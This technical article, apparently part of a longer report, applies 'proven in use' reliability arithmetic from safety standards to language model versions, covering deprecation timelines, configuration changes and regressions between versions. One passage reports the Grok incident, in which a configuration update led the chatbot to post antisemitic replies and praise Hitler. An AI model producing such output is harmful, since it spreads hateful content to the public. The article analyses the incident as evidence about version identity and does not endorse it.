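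The railway recommendation requires by far the least service history. ISO 26262 requires the most hours but the lowest confidence, and its definition of a candidate allows products that are very similar but not identical to the old one. IEC 61511 gives the most discretion to the organisation that wants the credit. This is a weakness if the operator is under pressure to keep old equipment, although the operator also bears the consequences. The nuclear position is the strictest, because even a perfect record does not replace the rest of the assessment.

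The schemes agree much more closely on how to treat changes. They all require the claimant to know which version produced the record, and a shared product name is not enough. Credit survives a change only if somebody has examined the change and found that it does not affect the relevant behaviour. A supplier's belief that the new version is better is insufficient, even if it is correct, because an improvement in one function can introduce a fault in another.

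These rules suit products made of separable parts. An engineer can trace which routines use a changed variable and often show that the shutdown function does not use it. But the developer of a retrained language model may have a complete list of the new training data and still be unable to rule out an effect on any of the model's behaviours.

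## How much failure-free service is enough

When software has never failed dangerously, its supplier can claim only that the rate of dangerous failures is probably below some limit, not that it is zero. The limit depends on how long the software has run.

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through two hours is the chance of getting through the first multiplied by the chance of getting through the second, so the chance of a clean record shrinks by the same proportion every hour. After t hours it is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. A supplier who wants to show that the rate is below λ chooses a small probability α and runs the software until a product with a rate of λ would have only that chance of a clean record:

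e^(−λt) = α, so t = −ln(α) / λ

Engineers call 1 − α the confidence level. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the software needs 3/λ hours without failure. At 99% confidence, it needs 4.6/λ hours.

For a system that acts on demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure on demand. If p is small, the number of demands needed without a failure is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. The approximation is close even for a modest target of 1 in 100, for which the exact formula gives 299 demands at 95% confidence and the approximation gives 300.

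A 95% confidence level means that software which fails to meet the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. To find the probability that a particular product meets the limit, which need not be 95%, an assessor also needs to estimate how likely that was before the test.

### The figures for each safety integrity level

At SIL 1 the hourly limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so a supplier needs 300,000 clean hours for 95% confidence and 460,000 for 99%. One copy running continuously would take 34 years to reach the lower figure. Each further level makes the limit ten times stricter and the record ten times longer, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out:

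| Level | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 46 million | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 460 million | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Ladkin's 2013 essay has the same hours for SIL 1 but labels them 90% and 95%. The formula gives 95% and 99%.

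The figures in Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the standard's own guidance, are ten times those of Ladkin and Littlewood. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table, which lists 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 billion for SIL 4 at 95% confidence. (Their SIL 1 entry at 99%, 460,000 hours, must be a misprint for 4.6 million, since it is lower than the entry at 95%.) The figures differ because each SIL covers a tenfold range of failure rates. Annex D uses the lowest rate in the range, while Ladkin and Littlewood use the highest, which is the limit a function actually has to meet. Their figures are therefore the right ones for judging whether the software meets its SIL. Annex D's figures make sense if the software gets only a tenth of the function's failure allowance, with the rest left for the sensor and valve.

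The sensor supplier in Ladkin's essay has 100 units in the field and half a million hours without a dangerous failure, which is enough for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. A customer then wants the sensor for a SIL 2 function, but the same record gives only 39% confidence in the SIL 2 limit, and the supplier is 2.5 million hours short. A hundred sensors add 876,000 hours a year, so the customer would have to wait almost three years and buys from a competitor instead.

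### Why the failure rate has to be constant

The formula assumes that every hour is equally risky, which is surprising for software because each fault has its own trigger and may appear irregularly. Schäbe and Braband justify this assumption with a theorem about combining many streams of rare events. If the streams are independent and none dominates, the combined stream has a nearly constant rate, whatever the individual patterns are. They compare this to how sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve.

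The theorem applies only if events outside the software trigger its faults at random and the pattern of those events stays the same over time. Each fault must cause failures rarely and independently of the others. After a failure, the operator must restart the system so that it continues running. The software must also stay unchanged, because a change can add or remove faults and so alter the failure rate. Other statistical models cover software that developers repair as they go, but estimating how the failure rate changes requires more than a total of failure-free hours.

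The Therac-25 gave about 50,000 treatments before its first accident, enough to support a claim of no more than one accident in about 17,000 treatments at 95% confidence. By Schäbe and Braband's figures, the next 50,000 treatments included six accidents, or one in about 8,300. This could have been bad luck, since a machine with an accident rate exactly at the claimed limit would have six or more accidents in 50,000 treatments about one time in twelve. But the operators may have triggered the typing fault more often as they gained practice, and the developers had probably modified the software in the meantime.

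Ladkin and Littlewood add that the software must start each demand from the same state, or the demands are not separate trials. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, over three times the number in the table. An operating system carries information forward from startup to shutdown, so only a whole run counts as one trial, and hardly any two runs have the same sequence of inputs. The client therefore has far fewer independent observations than logged hours, and no realistic way to show that future runs will resemble the logged ones.

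A language model that keeps nothing between conversations comes closer to meeting this condition, if the assessor counts a whole conversation as one demand. A model that works on a task for days and relies on its own earlier notes is more like the operating system.

### What happens when demands are not independent

Failures often cluster. A storm gives an aircraft's control system one difficult input after another, and a program that has corrupted its own data may keep failing until someone restarts it. A language model may receive thousands of nearly identical requests from one customer's automated process. If it handles the first correctly, it will probably handle the rest correctly too, so they add little evidence. If 1,000 customers each send 1,000 near-copies of a different request, the million requests may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent ones. The failure rate that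 a failure-free record can support would then be about 1 in 330 requests instead of about 1 in 330,000.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model clustering with two quantities, the probability p that any given demand fails and the probability c that a failure is followed by another. The demands are independent if c equals p, but if c is larger, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − c).

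If a system has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and c is 0.9, its failures come in runs averaging ten, so a new run begins only about once in 100,000 demands. Ruling out such a system with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 clean demands instead of 30,000. If c is 1, every demand has the same result as the first, so the system has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, and tests after the first add no information.

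An assessor seldom knows how strong the correlation is. Salako and Zhao let the assessor state a degree of doubt instead, such as a 5% chance that the demands are positively correlated. They consider every set of detailed beliefs that fits this statement and report the lowest confidence that any of them would justify. In their examples, where the target is a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, this confidence at first rises about as fast as it would for independent tests, then levels off, and finally falls towards zero as failure-free tests continue.

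The fall occurs because even a good system will eventually fail if its demands are independent, so a longer run of successes is harder to reconcile with independence. The other explanation is a bad system whose tests all come out the same way, perhaps because they are too easy or because the checking method misses failures. This possibility is remote at first, but it becomes relatively more likely as the run continues.

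A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), considers software that might have no faults at all, such as a very simple reactor protection system. For such software, confidence levels off without falling. By the paper's formula, an assessor who starts 70% sure that the software is perfect, with a 5% doubt about correlation, can never be more than about 93% confident. The paper also finds that a few isolated failures can sometimes leave an assessor more confident than a clean record would, because the failures show that the tests can produce different results.

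These results are deliberately worst-case, and the drop to zero depends on allowing for perfect correlation, which is unlikely in practice. Still, a developer should not expect the millionth request of a familiar kind to provide as much evidence of reliability as the first.

### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Some reliability targets are too high to demonstrate through failure-free service, even if every assumption holds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This requirement is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But if a program has run for t hours without failure, an observer with no other information should give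 it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. To give even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion, which would take one copy of the program 114,000 years.

A strong prior belief can make up for a short failure-free record, but then the conclusion rests mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must almost believe in those odds before testing starts. Products with very many copies in service can eventually build up the necessary record, but only after their users have taken the risk.

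### How long a version stays in service

A language model can have a great many users, so it accumulates service much faster than an aircraft system does. But each version has only a limited time in which to do so. If a version receives r independent demands a day for T days without a dangerous failure, its own record supports, at 95% confidence, a failure probability of about

3 / (rT)

and no lower. A developer who wants to claim more needs other evidence, perhaps from older versions, with an argument for why it still applies.

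The developers' pages show how large T can be. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, as retired exactly a year later, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated 29 September 2025, as retired after 14 months. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, dated 7 August 2025, on 11 December 2026, and GPT-5.1, dated 13 November 2025, on 1 April 2027, each after a little over 16 months. A fine-tuned version goes out of service with its base model, so a version made late in that model's life has less time in service.

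New versions arrive much more often than old ones retire. Anthropic's earliest possible retirement dates for the five Opus models from 4.6 to 5.5 are 42 to 70 days apart. If each date falls a year after release, as the pattern suggests, a new Opus appeared about every eight weeks in 2026. Specialised models can change quickly too. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, the same day the company gave notice that it would retire GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview.

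The time available therefore depends on how often the customer changes versions. A customer who always moves to the newest model may have eight weeks of service on each version, while one who stays with a single dated version may have 16 months. The table shows the lowest failure probability that a failure-free record of each length can support.

| Independent demands a day | After 8 weeks | After 16 months |
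|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 16 million |

The 16-month figures are less useful than they look. A customer who reaches them on the day the model shuts down has excellent evidence but can no longer use the model. A customer who needs the evidence before relying on the model has to collect it early, and can then use it only for the months that remain.

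For a system that runs continuously, the calculation uses hours. If 10,000 copies of one version each monitor a separate machine for eight weeks, they run for a total of 13.4 million hours. If none fails dangerously, the record supports a rate of no more than about one dangerous failure in 4.5 million hours, at 95% confidence. This meets the SIL 2 limit of one in a million hours, which the fleet would have reached in less than two weeks. The SIL 3 limit needs 30 million hours, or 18 weeks, and by then the developer might have replaced the version twice. On the stricter Annex D figures, the same eight weeks would support only SIL 1.

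Protection against rare events is much harder to support. If a model must shut down a reactor when the pressure gets too high, and this happens once a year at each plant, 10,000 plants would produce only about 1,500 demands in eight weeks. A record without failures would support a failure probability of about 1 in 500. With a single plant, the version would most likely be out of use before it faced a single demand.

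### Records that contain failures

A popular general-purpose model often gets enough use. A million independent requests a day for eight weeks would support a failure probability of 1 in 19 million, if none of them led to a dangerous failure. But a record that large will include failures. Language models give wrong answers often enough for ordinary users to notice, and if people rely on the answers for something important, some of the errors will be dangerous. Salako and Zhao make the same point about self-driving cars, whose machine-learning software nobody can expect to be free of faults.

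If a failure occurs and nobody changes the software, the 3 in 3/(rT) becomes a larger number, which comes from the same chi-squared table that carmakers use. For a version that has handled 560,000 independent demands, or 10,000 a day for eight weeks, the results at 95% confidence are:

| Dangerous failures in the record | Number that replaces 3 | Failure probability supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1 in 190,000 |
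| 1 | 4.7 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 10 | 17 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 100 | 118 | 1 in 4,700 |

Doubling the length of a failure-free record halves the failure probability it supports. A single failure weakens the claim by more than a third. With a hundred failures, the claim is already close to the observed average of 1 failure in 5,600 demands, and ten times as many demands with ten times as many failures would only improve it to 1 in 5,300. Once failures arrive steadily, more service only makes the estimate of the same failure probability more precise.

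In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the chance that software will handle its next m demands correctly. They base this on its past successes and failures and on the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the assessor's other evidence. Each success raises the chance and each failure lowers it.

A developer will normally want to fix the faults that a record reveals, but doing so creates a new version, and later fixes bring smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The most troublesome faults had appeared early. The remaining faults took longer to find, and removing them made less difference.

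A low failure probability may still be far too high for a busy system. A probability of 1 in 5,600 per request falls in the SIL 3 band for functions that act less than once a year. Hourly limits apply instead to a function that handles 10,000 requests a day. At the same probability, that function would fail dangerously almost twice a day, more than 7,000 times the rate that SIL 1 allows.

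## When a changed system is still the same item

Every count of service hours assumes that the hours belong to one item, so someone has to decide which changes make it a different item. Under Schäbe and Braband's strict rule for ordinary software, even a bug fix usually makes a component a different one.

### Why a bug fix breaks the record

Schäbe and Braband start from the requirements for a good statistical sample. An assessor who adds up the operating hours of many units assumes that the units are alike. Correcting a unit changes the property that matters most, the set of inputs that make it fail, so it is no longer like the uncorrected units.

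Suppose a program handles 30,000 demands and fails ten times, always because of the same fault, and the developer repairs that fault. If the repair changes nothing else, the new program would have handled all 30,000 correctly. If the repair also breaks the handling of an input that makes up 1 in 500 demands, the new program would have failed about 60 times. The record is the same in both cases because it comes from the old program.

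Even a perfect repair does not justify deleting the old failures from the record. If the ten failures had come from ten different faults, each seen once, there would probably be other faults that had not shown up yet, and deleting the failures would remove the evidence for them.

The word "usually" allows for exceptions. A supplier who can show that a repair affects only one part of a program might keep using the existing evidence for the rest. Ladkin's temperature sensor example illustrates what the supplier would have to show.

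### The sensor that failed with unchanged software

In Ladkin's essay, an earlier version of the sensor supplier's software, V1.4, had run for up to a year in 100 sensors. It had accumulated half a million hours without a dangerous failure, which was enough for SIL 1. That record had already stopped counting before the supplier ran short of hours for a SIL 2 customer.

Then the maker of the sensor's peripheral chips, which support the main processor, stopped producing the 8-bit model and offered a compatible 16-bit one. The chip maker had extensive tests and analyses to show that the new chip carried out every old instruction exactly as before. The sensor's supplier checked these and the driver code that operates the chips, and concluded that any deviation would occur less than once in 100 million hours. Because V1.4 had not changed, the supplier relied on the old sensor's record when offering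 the new one. An assessor could accept this under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which required only "sufficiently similar" use.

Conditions in the new customer's plant were harsher. In the old plants, the air was normally about 100°C. Occasionally something went wrong and the temperature rose as high as 500°C, with caustic substances in the air. After some hours the operators shut the plant down, and the sensor's software restarted when the plant did. In the new plant, such conditions were normal for a few hours every day, and the operators did not shut the plant down.

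The new chips were more sensitive to these conditions and reported errors more often, sometimes four at once. V1.4 could handle errors, but it only had enough memory to log four together twice. The third time, the log overflowed and the software crashed. In the old plants, a restart had always cleared the memory before this could happen. The sensor in the new plant failed dangerously about every two weeks, while SIL 1 allows one such failure in about 11 years.

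The supplier had carefully compared how the chips executed instructions, but not how often they reported errors, which was the difference that mattered. The new sensor was therefore not the same item as the old one, even though it ran an exact copy of the software, and the change in use exposed the difference.

### Keeping credit for the kernel

The supplier corrected the memory problem, called the result V1.5, and carried out an impact analysis to check that the correction had introduced no new bugs. Ladkin does not accept that this makes V1.5 proven in use. V1.4 had been "disproven in use", and nobody knew how many similar faults remained. The supplier also could not be sure it had noticed every earlier failure, because the part that crashed also kept the log.

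So the supplier tried a more ambitious change in V1.5. V1.4 had a kernel, which processed the temperature data, and a separate logging part. V1.5 kept the kernel unchanged but had a logging part written from scratch. The supplier still had the kernel's full specification and arguments that the code met it, some of them formal proofs. A further impact analysis found no harmful interaction between the two parts, and the assessors were satisfied.

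The kernel kept its development evidence, but the supplier did not carry over its half million operating hours. The supplier claimed proven-in-use status for V1.5 only after that version had itself run for 300,000 hours. The nuclear regulators might have allowed more credit, since under their position old experience can count for parts that a later release has not affected. But the kernel's old hours came from mild conditions and would have supported only a claim about similar plants.

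Even this limited credit depended on how the developers had built the software. If they had mixed processing and logging in the same code, there would have been no unchanged part to credit. Without a specification of what the kernel was supposed to do, nobody could have proved that it did it. Separate modules can also still affect each other. In V1.4 a fault in the log had stopped the temperature readings, so the impact analysis had to show that the new log could not do the same. Ladkin's supplier is lucky to have both the modules and the specifications, and many real suppliers of old software would have neither.

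### Impact analysis for a neural network

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, consider five ways to fit machine-learning components into functional safety standards, including proven in use. They see no objection in principle to crediting a learned component for long service, but they read the standards as requiring a completely identical software binary (the file the processor runs) on a completely identical microprocessor, with a record of a year or longer.

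They also explain why an engineer cannot relax that requirement for a retrained model as Ladkin's supplier did for the kernel. Engineers find it hard to understand a network's internal structure, so they struggle to trace a wrong output to its cause or to keep the requirements, design and implementation consistent. An impact analysis of retraining therefore cannot identify which behaviours have changed, and the developer has to validate the whole system again.

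Morikawa and Matsubara score each approach from 0 to 3 for development work, hardware cost, difficulty, and work after retraining, with low scores better. Proven in use ties for the best total because the developer needs only to collect and evaluate data. But it gets the worst possible score for work after retraining, with the remark "relearning is not allowed". A separate safety monitor costs more to build but scores best on this criterion, since the developer needs only to test that the retrained model still works with the rest of the system. The scores are rough judgements, but they show that relying on service history takes little work for a developer who is willing to leave the model unchanged.

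In 2023 Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues proposed a middle course in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*: retraining only some layers of a network and freezing the others. (A layer is one stage of the calculation, which passes its results to the next.) The developer would reassess the new data and the retrained layers, and might reuse the existing evidence about the old data and the frozen layers. This could save a lot of work. If a vision system has to recognise one new type of object, for example, nobody needs to recheck the labels on all the old pictures.

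But frozen layers are not much like Ladkin's kernel. The kernel produced the temperature reading, and the rewritten part only kept a log. In a network where the later layers are retrained, the unchanged part produces intermediate results and the changed part turns them into an answer. Evidence that the intermediate results are unchanged therefore does not show that the answers are unchanged. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for the partial assurance of a model that learns in stages.

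An assessor could also keep the old record and add an allowance for the change, if it were possible to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique that provides such a limit and doubt that one will appear soon. They say that deep learning in general offers no guarantee, before a model is trained on new data, about how the training will change it. This applies even to most methods of "knowledge editing" and "unlearning", which try to change or remove particular things a model has learned and are the nearest equivalent to a bug fix.

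A developer can compare the model before and after a change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing either its profile of abilities or its answers to individual questions. Individual answers are more useful for a safety claim, because two versions can have the same score while failing on different questions. They also propose experiments to test whether simple measures, such as the amount of data or computation used in fine-tuning, predict how much behaviour changes. These methods are reasonable, but like regression tests they provide no information about inputs that nobody compared, so they do not yet amount to an impact analysis. Examining which weights changed has a similar limitation until engineers can say which behaviours each weight does not affect.

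### What belongs to a model version

A version of a language model includes everything that can affect its answers, not only the weights:

| Part | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model calculates each word | The developer fine-tunes the model |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits the computer keeps in its calculations | The operator stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 |
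| System prompt | Gives standing instructions with every request | The operator adds a limit on the length of answers |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or use other programs | A search tool starts to return ten results instead of three |
| Sampling and effort settings | Control how randomly the software picks words and how much the model reasons first | The operator lowers the default effort |
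| Serving software | Runs the calculation and decides how much of a conversation the model receives | An update drops older parts of long conversations |

Even a change that seems purely technical can alter a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues give more efficient algorithms and different hardware as examples of changes that need not do so. Often they will not, but they can change the order of a calculation, which can affect the answer because computers round their results. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of such operations for each word. If two candidate words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide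 between them, and every later word depends on that choice.

### Behaviour that changed while the weights did not

In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, a programming tool built on Anthropic's models, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the tool appear frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
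- On 26 March an update was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn as well, so the model seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool uses to 25. It removed the line on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two different models.

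None of these changes altered the weights, and customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected. The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and the new prompt line had gone through weeks of internal testing without a regression in the evaluations Anthropic ran at the time.

According to these dates, someone who used Claude Opus 4.6 at the default setting encountered five combinations of the three changes between 4 March and 20 April. A log that recorded only the model's name would show one version throughout. With 1,000 independent demands a day and no dangerous failures, the whole period would seem to support a failure probability of about 1 in 16,000. But each combination should be counted separately. The longest lasted 22 days and supports about 1 in 7,300, while the shortest lasted three days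 and supports 1 in 1,000.

A more alarming case involved Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. On the night of 7 July 2025, its developer, xAI, updated code that prepares the chatbot's input. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally restored old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

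xAI tested different instructions and identified the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and others told it to reflect the tone of the post and reply like a human. These lines led Grok to echo extremist views already present in a conversation. The technology site Wccftech quotes xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

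That statement is convenient for xAI, and only partly right. The update explains why Grok's behaviour changed that night, but a model with different weights might have refused to praise Hitler even when given the same instructions. The behaviour came from the combination of weights and instructions, so a good record with one set of instructions is weak evidence of how the same weights will behave with another.

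### Five hard cases

Under the strict rule, any change to the configuration produces a new version. Even so, somebody might be able to show that the old evidence applies after a particular change.

The number of weights a developer alters is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior will change. If one weight out of billions changes only in its last decimal place, most answers will probably stay the same. But a weight multiplies a value that then goes into a sum, so changing it from 0.01 to 1,000 could swamp everything else in that sum. A developer who replayed a million old requests and got a million identical answers would have good evidence that the change rarely matters for requests of that kind, but that evidence would come from testing the new version, not from the size of the change.

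Compression changes nearly all the weights slightly. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so the computer has to round heavily, even if it scales the values to make good use of those 16. The purpose is to make the model cheaper to run without changing its behaviour, and a well-compressed model may score nearly the same on ordinary tests. But a safety claim depends on failures too rare to show up in those scores. If the old version failed once in 100,000 demands and the compressed one fails once in 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions would most likely show no failures in either. The compressed model is therefore a new item and needs its own record, or at least a much larger comparison than developers usually need to judge quality.

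Some kinds of fine-tuning train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. This case most closely resembles Ladkin's sensor, because the original weights remain unchanged in their own file. But the adapter can still change any answer. Some credit can carry over if ordinary code decides when to use the adapter. Suppose a company uses one only for requests in German. Engineers can inspect the code that switches it on and off like any other software. If they can show that the switch works and that loading the adapter does not disturb the serving software, English requests still run on the old version and keep its record, while German requests start with no record. This partial credit comes from the switch rather than from any property of the network.

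A record earned under an old system prompt does not carry over to a new one, even if the prompt is treated as only an input and the item is therefore unchanged. In the formula for the probability of failure on demand, the change would then be in P, the mix of inputs, instead of F, the program's response. But no past request contained the new prompt, so the old and new uses have no inputs in common, and the same-use condition fails instead of the same-item condition. A prompt is easy to change back, and a company that restores the exact old configuration can resume the old count, provided that nothing else has changed in the meantime.

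Finally, a developer might repeat the entire training with the same code and data but a different random seed, the number that determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples. This produces a different set of weights, whereas compiling the same source code twice should produce the same program. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) says a network should ideally make the same decisions whatever the order of its training data, and cites research by Ross Anderson's group that found publicly available networks whose decisions depended on that order. Ladkin suspects this is a case of underspecification, where the training data and method leave open which of many possible models will result. The rerun is like a second team of programmers working from the same specification, so evidence about the data and the development process applies to both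 models, but the service history of one does not carry over to the other.

Shared parts are therefore an unreliable guide to shared behaviour. The update changed Grok's behaviour without changing its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose planks have all been replaced, to raise the opposite possibility that a model with entirely new parts might still behave as before. If a developer could show that, the old model's record would be relevant again, but at present the only way to show it is to test the new model about as thoroughly as the claim requires.

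### What the law counts as the same model

The same question arises in European Union law, because the AI Act places duties on the provider of each general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the answer depends on who makes the change. For the original developer, a model begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and it is still the same model after anything the developer later does to it, including fine-tuning and compression. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers work in overlapping steps that make it difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins.

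If another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training computation as an indication of such a change. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, that means more than 10²⁵. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10²⁵ as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says that few modifications may reach the threshold at present.

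This rule would be far too lenient for deciding whether service history still applies. Fine-tuning with 10²¹ operations would use a ten-thousandth of the threshold in the example and could still affect any answer. A new system prompt involves no training at all. The law also treats the same change differently depending on who makes it, even though the effect on the model's failures would be the same. The law and a service-history test would agree about a complete rerun of the training, because the law treats the result of a new pre-training run as a new model.

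This is not a contradiction, because the Commission is deciding who must write documentation, respect copyright and assess risks. It also does not treat old evidence as permanently valid, since providers must keep the documentation up to date, and those whose models pose systemic risks must reassess those risks throughout the model's life.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems consider the whole system and its intended purpose, which is closer to the safety engineers' approach. As Pacchiardi and colleagues explain, a change the provider did not plan for in the original assessment is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system may then need a new assessment. The act's introductory text gives a change of operating system as one possible trigger.

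## How much behaviour changes from one model version to the next

Under the strict rule, a developer's count of service restarts at zero after every change to a model. This is prudent if new versions are often worse in some respect, even when they are better overall, but excessive if they can do everything the old ones did.

A regression, which researchers also call a "negative flip", is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. Suppose a company runs two versions of a model on 100,000 past requests, and the old version gets 90,000 right. The new version corrects 6,000 of the old version's 10,000 mistakes but fails on 3,000 requests that the old version got right. The company can truthfully announce that accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, but 43% of the new version's 7,000 mistakes are regressions.

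The same sum works for the probability of failure on demand:

new failure probability = old failure probability + regressions − corrections

Regressions and corrections are both measured as shares of all demands. Corrections cannot exceed the old version's failure probability, because an update can only correct failures that existed, but regressions have no such limit. A more reliable version therefore leaves less for an update to correct and more for it to break. For example, if the old version fails once in 100,000 demands, a perfect update removes that one failure, while an update that breaks 1 in 1,000 demands raises the failure rate about 100-fold.

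### Image classifiers and two versions of GPT-4

Researchers first measured regressions in programs that name the main object in a photograph. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of one large network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of the differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images and leave the accuracy unchanged. Even moving from AlexNet, an early network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 introduced new errors on about 3% of the images.

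A developer can train a new model specifically to reduce regressions. Yan and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one had got right. Regressions fell from 6.4% of the images to 2.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. A developer who reports only average accuracy has no particular reason to do this.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known early comparison for language models, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about as good as guessing, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. GPT-4 improved on questions that require combining several facts but answered fewer sensitive questions. Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

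The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that some of these drops came from a change in formatting, not a loss of ability. The June version tended to surround its code with marks that chat windows use to display code neatly. The researchers ran each answer unedited, so the marks caused an error even when the code was correct.

They were right that this says little about how well GPT-4 could program, but it matters a great deal for a service record. If a controller accepts only the single word "close" and the new version puts the word in bold type, the valve may stay open, which is a dangerous failure however capable the model is.

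### Regressions in more recent updates

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures regressions in five updates within four families of open models. Each model answered every question once, with random word choice switched off. The table shows the results for a set of difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and a set of school arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

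| Update | Difficult questions: change in accuracy | Correct answers lost | Arithmetic: change in accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 234 of 826 | +12.7 | 132 of 559 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 274 of 999 | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 |
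| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 | +35.6 | 32 of 657 |

On the difficult questions, each new version got wrong 25% to 29% of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly, whether accuracy rose by 14 points or fell slightly. On arithmetic, the share ranged from 2.6% to 24%. The change in accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how many previously correct answers became wrong.

Luck explains some of the losses on the difficult questions, which have up to ten options and which the models had to answer without working through the problem. If Qwen 2.5 knew some answers and guessed the rest, about 195 of its 1,245 correct answers were lucky, and a successor guessing afresh would lose about 175 of them. That would leave about 190 losses that luck doesn't explain. Arithmetic problems are almost impossible to guess, which may be one reason the losses there were usually smaller.

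An assessor can only partly predict regressions from the old version's confidence. When an answer that was lost on the difficult questions was compared with one that was kept, the old model had been less confident about the lost one in 74% to 84% of pairs. On one of the two programming tests the figure ranged from 44% to 64%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Sheng and Lu tried several other warning signs and found none that worked for every task and every update.

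Asking each question once can mislead, because a model that picks words partly at random may answer correctly today and wrongly tomorrow. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each question ten times. He used 2,000 of the same difficult questions and two of the same updates, and counted a change only if it was too large to put down to this randomness:

- From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 11.0% of the questions improved, 10.3% got worse and 78.7% did not reliably change.
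- From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 15.3% improved, 12.7% got worse and 72.0% did not reliably change.

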